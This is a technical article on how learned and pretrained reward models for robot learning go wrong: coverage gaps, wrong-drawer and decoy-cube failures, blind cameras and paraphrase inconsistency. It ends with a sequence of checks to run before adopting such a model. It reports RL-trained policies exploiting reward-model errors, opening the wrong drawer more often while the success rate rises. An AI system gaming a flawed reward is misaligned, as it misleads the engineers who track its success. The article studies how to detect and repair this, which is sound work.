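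Rating a finished rollout, as the feeding robot's pass marks do, avoids the problem because the rating doesn't depend on what the policy would have done next. Labels that estimate the chance of success partway through a rollout do depend on the policy's later actions.

### Where the distinction is sharp, and where it is a matter of degree

The distinction between a coverage gap and a reward-model error is clear in extreme cases. If a spoon at the lips and a spoon at the cheek look identical to the camera, more labels won't help. But a flexible network with the right inputs needs only labels from the region it has missed.

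Many cases fall between a coverage gap and a reward-model error because a learned reward depends on both the labels and the model. Suppose a reward model can only multiply the signed position $x$ by a weight. Frontal labels need a negative weight and labels from behind the head need a positive one, so adding labels from behind the head either changes little or makes the frontal scores worse. The refit test then indicates a reward-model error. If the model has $|x|$ as a second input, the same new labels fix the problem and the test indicates a coverage gap. A model that already favoured $|x|$ might have been right behind the head without any new labels. The engineer can still find out which repair works, even though it makes little sense to ask whether the data or the model was really to blame.

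Amin and colleagues distinguish two failures of learned rewards, but their distinction only partly matches the one between coverage gaps and reward-model errors. In their "misspecification" example, a robot learns to avoid laptops instead of keeping liquids away from electronics. In their "misgeneralisation" example, a reward that is right about paintbrushes gives moulding clay an arbitrary value. The clay is a coverage gap if the reward model can recognise clay. The laptop rule may be one too, and Amin and colleagues attribute such mistakes partly to limited coverage. Rollouts with coffee near a phone, or with a dry cup near a laptop, would correct the rule if the reward model had inputs for liquids and electronics. If its only input were the distance to the laptop, it could not represent the right rule, and this would be a reward-model error.

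Theories of uncertainty draw the lines in a similar way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate three sources of error in a prediction:

- randomness in the outcome itself, which corresponds here to raters who disagree;
- uncertainty about which candidate in the chosen class of models is best, which more data can reduce and which covers the coverage gap;
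- the difference between the best candidate in that class and the best possible predictor, which corresponds to reward-model error.

Whether an outcome looks random depends on the inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes of points that become perfectly separable when the learner receives a second feature. Similarly, when one camera films the spoon at the cheek, identical images pass 40% of the time and fail 60% of the time, which looks like noise until a second camera reveals a pattern. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes more generally that a richer model can explain variation that must be treated as irreducible noise in a simpler one.

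*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use the two terms in conflicting ways, and proposes reasoning instead about how much new data should be expected to reduce uncertainty. The refit test measures something close to this expected reduction for one source of data. Young's results explain why the source must be specified and why ensemble disagreement can't replace the test. In one experiment, an ensemble's disagreement shrank by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

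Sometimes the existing labels are enough if the engineer weights them differently, although reweighting cannot help in a region with no labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains a language model's reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to labelled answers that the current policy is likely to produce. For the feeding robot, the 8 unusual rollouts would each get a weight of 15 and the 392 frontal ones about 0.7. The unusual rollouts would then supply 30% of the total weight, up from 2%, but the whole set would be only about as informative as 80 equally weighted rollouts. If reweighting alone corrects the novel errors, the existing labels were sufficient and the original training gave the relevant ones too little weight.

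*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that changing a model's design can only help so much when the data can't separate causes from coincidences, and recommends collecting data in which the experimenter controls the relevant factors. For the feeding robot, that would mean varying the direction of approach while keeping speed, lighting and the amount of food constant. If the reward model has the right inputs, a few dozen rollouts planned this way could well be more informative than several hundred of whatever the policy happened to do.

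## Checking pretrained visual reward models

So far we have assumed that the engineer trained the reward model and knows which rollouts the raters judged. Many engineers now download a pretrained reward model instead. It takes a video of the robot and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a score without any labels from the engineer's own robot. Such a model can score a new robot wrongly even before the policy drifts.

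### How these models score a video

RoboReward grades a finished rollout from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal changed, a 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement, and a 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built it by fine-tuning an open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, in sizes of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. These were all successes, so the team gave each one a 5 and then made failures out of them in two ways:

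- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot has made only partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf.
- They cut successful videos short, so that the task is unfinished at the last frame.

Natural failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies from 0 to 100, all on one type of robot.

Liang and colleagues describe Robometer's three outputs as progress at each frame, the probability of success, and a preference between two rollouts. Its training data contain more than a million trajectories, including some failed and clumsy ones, from 21 platforms. Large Reward Models, another family, have separate outputs for progress, completion and the order of two moments, and these outputs can contradict one another. GVL needs no training. It prompts a general vision-language model to estimate how complete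 the task is in each frame, with the frames shuffled so that the model can't simply score later ones higher.

These models can provide useful rewards. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm with the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. Its success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. At moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with a person. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

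### Coverage when the labels are someone else's

Estimating a density ratio requires a sample of the labelled states, which the engineer doesn't have when a model's training data are private. RoboReward's data are public, but coverage is still unclear because each label applies to a video and an instruction together. The labels may cover a video of a drawer opening when the instruction is "open the top drawer" but not when it is "open the middle drawer". Most of the low grades also come from altering the instruction or cutting the video, then checking the result with a language model. For those grades, no rater saw the robot fail.

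Lee and colleagues have some evidence on whether labels on one robot cover another. They trained the smaller RoboReward without the manufactured failures, which left RoboArena as the only source of bad behaviour. The mean error on RoboArena videos barely changed (0.80 of a grade, against 0.81 with all the data), but the error averaged over all the robots rose from 0.85 to 1.45. So failures on one type of robot did not cover the others. However, the manufactured failures may help only with failures of the same kind, since much of the wider test set contains them and they barely affected the error on natural failures.

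Errors also vary a lot by robot. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest overall error of 22 models, at 0.67 of a grade, but on videos of one two-armed robot it was off by 1.39 grades. An engineer with a new robot can't know in advance which of these figures applies. It is more practical to collect a small reference set of rollouts from the robot, camera and instruction the engineer will use than to try to measure distance from the original training data.

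### When success and a particular failure rise together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint, shows how much such a reference set can reveal. In its main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it starts partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. All other unsuccessful rollouts count as "other failures", and in most of these the arm achieves very little.

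They started from a policy trained only on demonstrations, which succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward, and separately using the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used for training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
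|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs on Robometer raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures were 9.2 points higher with Robometer than with true completion, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in failures.

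Robometer's published recipe ends a rollout once the success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, that rule stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

The policies behaved the same way on a real arm. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy and the simulation-trained policies on a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer and were 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion.

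### Why the accuracy figure looked good

Before any training, Robometer separated the starting policy's successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. But between successes and wrong-object failures the AUROC was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

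$$A=\lambda A_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of these and 352 others, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. With an AUROC of 0.914 against the other failures, the average is $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914$, or 0.85. Robometer easily recognised rollouts in which nothing much happened, and those made up most of the test.

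Lee and colleagues were more favourable about held-out accuracy, finding a correlation of 0.83 in simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. The two results are compatible, because Lee and colleagues compared an untrained model with models at several stages of training, which differ greatly in accuracy, and they measured success. Success also rose in the drawer task, but a count of successes can't show how the remaining failures changed.

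### The exponential tilt

A standard result about reinforcement learning explains which outcomes grow. Suppose training maximises the mean reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so that a large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best policy then produces each rollout $\tau$ in proportion to

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

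Each rollout keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For a class of outcomes $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, the new share is

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]}{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, the share of $c$ grows exactly when its mean reward is above the mean over all rollouts. The share can therefore grow even when the mean reward of $c$ is below the mean of the successes.

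For the starting policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 on successes, 0.61 on wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 on the other failures. A rough calculation gives every rollout the mean score of its class and sets $\beta$ to 0.5. This multiplies the shares of the three classes by about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. Once the shares are rescaled to add up to 1, successes go from 17% to 30%, wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, and other failures from 69% to 47%. Wrong-object failures therefore become more common along with successes, even though Robometer scores the right drawer slightly higher than the wrong one.

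Under stronger optimisation the highest scores matter most, and these can go to rollouts with the wrong drawer. In a restricted experiment, Luo and colleagues kept the policy network fixed and trained only a choice among 24 noise sequences that steer it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Across 26 settings, the formula's predicted change in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured change. Full training also creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed, and the formula then predicts the direction of change better than its size.

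### A check on the starting policy

The formula needs only rollouts from the policy as it is before training. Luo and colleagues turn it into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy, between 120 and 512 times in their studies.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each rollout with the reward model.
4. Expect trouble if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

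One training run uses 5,040 rollouts, so labelling a few hundred takes little effort by comparison. On a real robot, a person can label them from the videos.

The rollouts used for comparison depend on the task. On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other outcome, so wrong-drawer rollouts are compared with all rollouts. In Luo and colleagues' second task, the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with another cube, the decoy, nearby. The starting policy picks a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target, and decoy stacks are compared with correct stacks. Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would favour a near-red decoy only when it was in that position.

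The table lists all nine studies. The last column gives the change in wrong-object failures minus the change under the true reward, in percentage points.

| Task | Reward | Prediction | Wrong-object rate, before and after | Difference from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | rise (made after training) | 14%, 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward | rise | 14%, 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | rise | 14%, 25% | +9.2 |
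| Drawer, another starting policy | Robometer | rise (made after training) | 17%, 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | no rise | 14%, 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Robometer | rise | 20%, 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | Robometer | no rise | 18%, 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys in second position | Robometer | no rise | 18%, 0% | 0.0 |
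| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Re-rendered Robometer | no rise | 20%, 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions held, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. The stacking results are the most convincing because swapping two cubes was enough to reverse the outcome. Still, the evidence is narrow because it comes from nine studies on two tasks, both about picking the wrong object.

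The check also worked on video from the real arm. Wrong-object failures by the starting policy averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all 120 trials. There were only ten such failures, but the gap is so large that the small sample hardly matters.

A small sample is more likely to miss a failure when the failure is rare. In the invented feeding example, 2% of the early rollouts approach from the side or behind. A sample of 120 would contain two or three of these on average, and 9% of such samples would contain none. The check can catch errors that exist before drift, but it can't include failures that the starting policy never produces, so the engineer still needs novelty scores for states that the policy reaches later.

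### Repairing the reward by putting objects back

Opening the upper drawer scores well because the video shows a drawer opening. To fix this, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state after each simulated rollout, moved every object the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, re-rendered the frames and scored them with the same Robometer. Rollouts that opened only the upper drawer now look like ones in which nothing happened, and their mean score fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

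Training on the re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion did. In the bad stacking arrangement, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained. On the real arm, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, with the same success rate. Re-rendering the frames without moving objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. Withholding reward whenever an unnamed object moved failed on the drawer task because successful rollouts also nudge the other drawers.

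The method requires a simulator during training and a reliable list of the objects the instruction names. It also would not help when the feeding robot moves the spoon behind the person's head, because the robot has moved the right object to the wrong place and there is nothing to put back.

### An error without drift

Every number in the drawer check comes from the starting policy, so policy drift did not cause Robometer's error. Training made an existing error more frequent. A reward model can therefore be wrong before the policy drifts, not only afterwards.

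Luo and colleagues found that Robometer recognises the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one. This could be a coverage gap in Robometer's own training data, and they suggest adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

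RoboReward complicates this explanation because it made the same mistake even though its training included thousands of videos with a deliberately wrong instruction. Its mean score was 0.95 for both successes and wrong-object failures. Liang and colleagues plausibly suggest that a changed instruction mostly teaches a model to recognise the wrong task, which is easier than noticing that one relation in the scene is wrong. The labels needed here would cover two almost identical videos under one instruction, with a different drawer open in each.

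At least one model trained on outcome labels works on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to 384 rollouts labelled with outcomes from the simulator, using features from the policy's own cameras. In six training runs on a second drawer layout, the classifier raised success by 15.8 points without raising wrong-object failures. But it was a new model with different inputs from Robometer's, and Luo and colleagues did not retrain Robometer. The refit test is needed to check whether the same labels would correct it.

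### Why failures are scarce

Reward models also give high scores to other kinds of bad behaviour. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, measuring how often each model ranked two rollouts of the same task in the same order as the human evaluator. The models were GVL with GPT-5; Robo-Dopamine, a fine-tuned vision-language model; and ReWiND, which learns from successful recordings and altered copies of them.

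On picking up and placing objects, the three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new orientation, and 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues scored each rollout by summing its frame scores, which can favour longer videos, so some of the disagreement may come from the method. The summing is a less likely explanation for their examples. In one, a robot that had to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, while all three models' scores kept rising.

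They blame a lack of bad examples. Collecting failures on a robot takes time and can break things, and dataset publishers usually remove failures because imitation learning needs good demonstrations. Language model developers, by contrast, can easily generate bad text.

Tian and colleagues tested whether information about failures helps GVL by adding it to the prompt, which requires no retraining. One version included short descriptions of common failures, which a language model condensed from the evaluators' comments on each task. Others added videos of real robots making those mistakes, some with a score for each moment of the video. Even a few real failure videos brought GVL's scores closer to human preferences and reduced the most serious false positives, and they helped more than descriptions alone. Because the failures came from the same tasks used in the test, the result supports collecting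 known failures of the task at hand, but is weaker evidence that failures on one task help with another.

### Scores that don't fall when progress is lost

A reward model that scores every moment should lower its score when the robot undoes its own work. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and general vision-language models for this with RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each task requirement became true and when it stopped being true. The benchmark compares these marks with the direction of change in a model's score from one second to the next.

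None of the reward models tracked lost progress reliably. The 4-billion-parameter version of Robometer detected 26% of the drops in progress, and only 18% of the drops it flagged were real. RoboReward at the same size detected 4%, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes.

The table shows why a popular measure misses the problem. The first column is the correlation between score and elapsed time on successful rollouts. The second is how well final scores rank rollouts by completion. The third combines precision and recall for falls, where 1 is perfect.

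| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of final results | Detection of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, 4 billion | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Large Reward Model, 8 billion | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Flora-Rewarder, 27 billion | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| A clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always reports progress gets a perfect score in the first column without using the video. Because about nine in ten of the changes in the benchmark are rises, it also beats half of the specialised single-camera models on a score that averages rises and falls.

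Final scores are considerably better than step-by-step rewards. The top tenth of rollouts ranked by Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. A model can therefore be good enough to pick the best of several rollouts, or to filter data, and still be a poor reward at each step. The hardest failure to detect was placing an object at the wrong destination, which looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction. General models detected dropped objects much more readily. This result is similar to the wrong-drawer problem, but it comes from different robots and many more models.

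### When the camera can't show the result

More than a third of the single camera views in RRM-Bench-1K don't show enough to judge the task fully. Liang and colleagues compared these with better views of the same moments, so that only the camera changed. Nearly every model did worse with the poorer view. None of the interfaces they tested could report that the evidence was insufficient. Most models that compared two images at a time reported progress even on views that showed nothing of the task.

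A result can be hidden from the camera in the very first rollout, before the policy has drifted, and a novelty score may be low because the image is familiar. Ordinary labels don't solve this problem, because good and bad rollouts produce the same image, as when the feeding robot's camera can't see the lips. Labels that mark whether the view is good enough could teach a reward model to abstain. The model would then give fewer scores that the image can't support, but the robot would still have no reward for those rollouts.

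Adding cameras can make up for a poor main view. Five models with a separate input for each camera all improved with extra cameras. For these five, a poor main view plus two others gave better results than a good view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one picture, did not improve. An engineer who adds a camera should therefore test whether the model uses it.

### Changing only the words

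The cleanest way to test a pretrained reward model is to reword the instruction and keep the video the same. If the model scores the same video differently for "place the radish in the bowl" and "the radish should end up in the bowl", at least one score is wrong, and the difference can't be due to the states the policy reached.

In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on 2,390 real-robot videos with 21,673 paraphrases and counted how often the same video received both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing grade (4 or 5). When paraphrases turned an action into a description of the goal, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 61% of videos, GPT-5.1 on 30%, and the two sizes of RoboReward on 9% and 11%. Replacing single words caused fewer contradictions in most models, with a rate of only 3% in RoboReward.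 Newer general models may do better, but within two model families the larger versions tended to be less stable.

The lowest rates are hard to distinguish from zero because some paraphrases may be faulty. Three language models had filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, but people also checked a sample and found that 1 of its 169 accepted paraphrases was still faulty. With about nine paraphrases per video, that rate would put a faulty one in roughly 5% of videos.

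When Jeung and colleagues had 11 models each pick the best of 20 rollouts, the models that contradicted themselves more tended to choose worse rollouts (correlation 0.88). Averaging the score over several paraphrases reduced contradictions but required extra queries. Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a penalty for inconsistent scores reduced its contradiction rate for goal descriptions from 20% to 6%. But RoboReward, which started from the same model, reached 9% without the penalty, so much of that gain probably came from training on robot scores rather than from the penalty.

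Passing this test proves little by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most consistent models, but its scores were still wrong by about one grade on average. A model that ignored the instruction would also be perfectly consistent. The engineer should therefore also change the instruction's meaning and check that the score changes. Robometer failed this second test when the instruction named the other drawer.

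### An order of checks before adoption

The cheapest checks come first, and a failure at any step makes the later ones less useful. No study has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Look through the reward model's camera.** Show raters a few dozen of the robot's own rollouts exactly as the reward model will receive them. If people can't judge the result, move or add a camera before testing anything else.
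2. **Change the instruction on fixed videos.** Try about seven paraphrases, since Jeung and colleagues found few new contradictions beyond that number. Then name a different object or destination. The score should stay the same in the first case and change in the second. This needs no new rollouts and hardly any labels.
3. **Sort the starting policy's failures.** Have raters label a few hundred rollouts and group the failures by what went wrong, with separate groups for those that look like success. For each group, compare the mean score with the mean of the rollouts it could replace. A single accuracy figure over all failures can hide the one that matters.
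4. **Test the use that the score will have.** For choosing among finished rollouts, it is enough that the final scores rank them well. For a reward at every step, include rollouts in which the robot drops something or undoes its work, and check that the score falls.
5. **Repair and repeat.** If a group of failures scores too high, label more of them alongside near-identical successes and run the refit test, or use re-rendering where a simulator makes it possible. Then go back to step 3 with the changed reward.
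6. **Train in short stages.** After each stage, have raters count every kind of failure in a random sample of new rollouts, without seeing the scores. From this point the policy is moving away from the reference set, and novelty scores measured against that set can show when it needs new labels.
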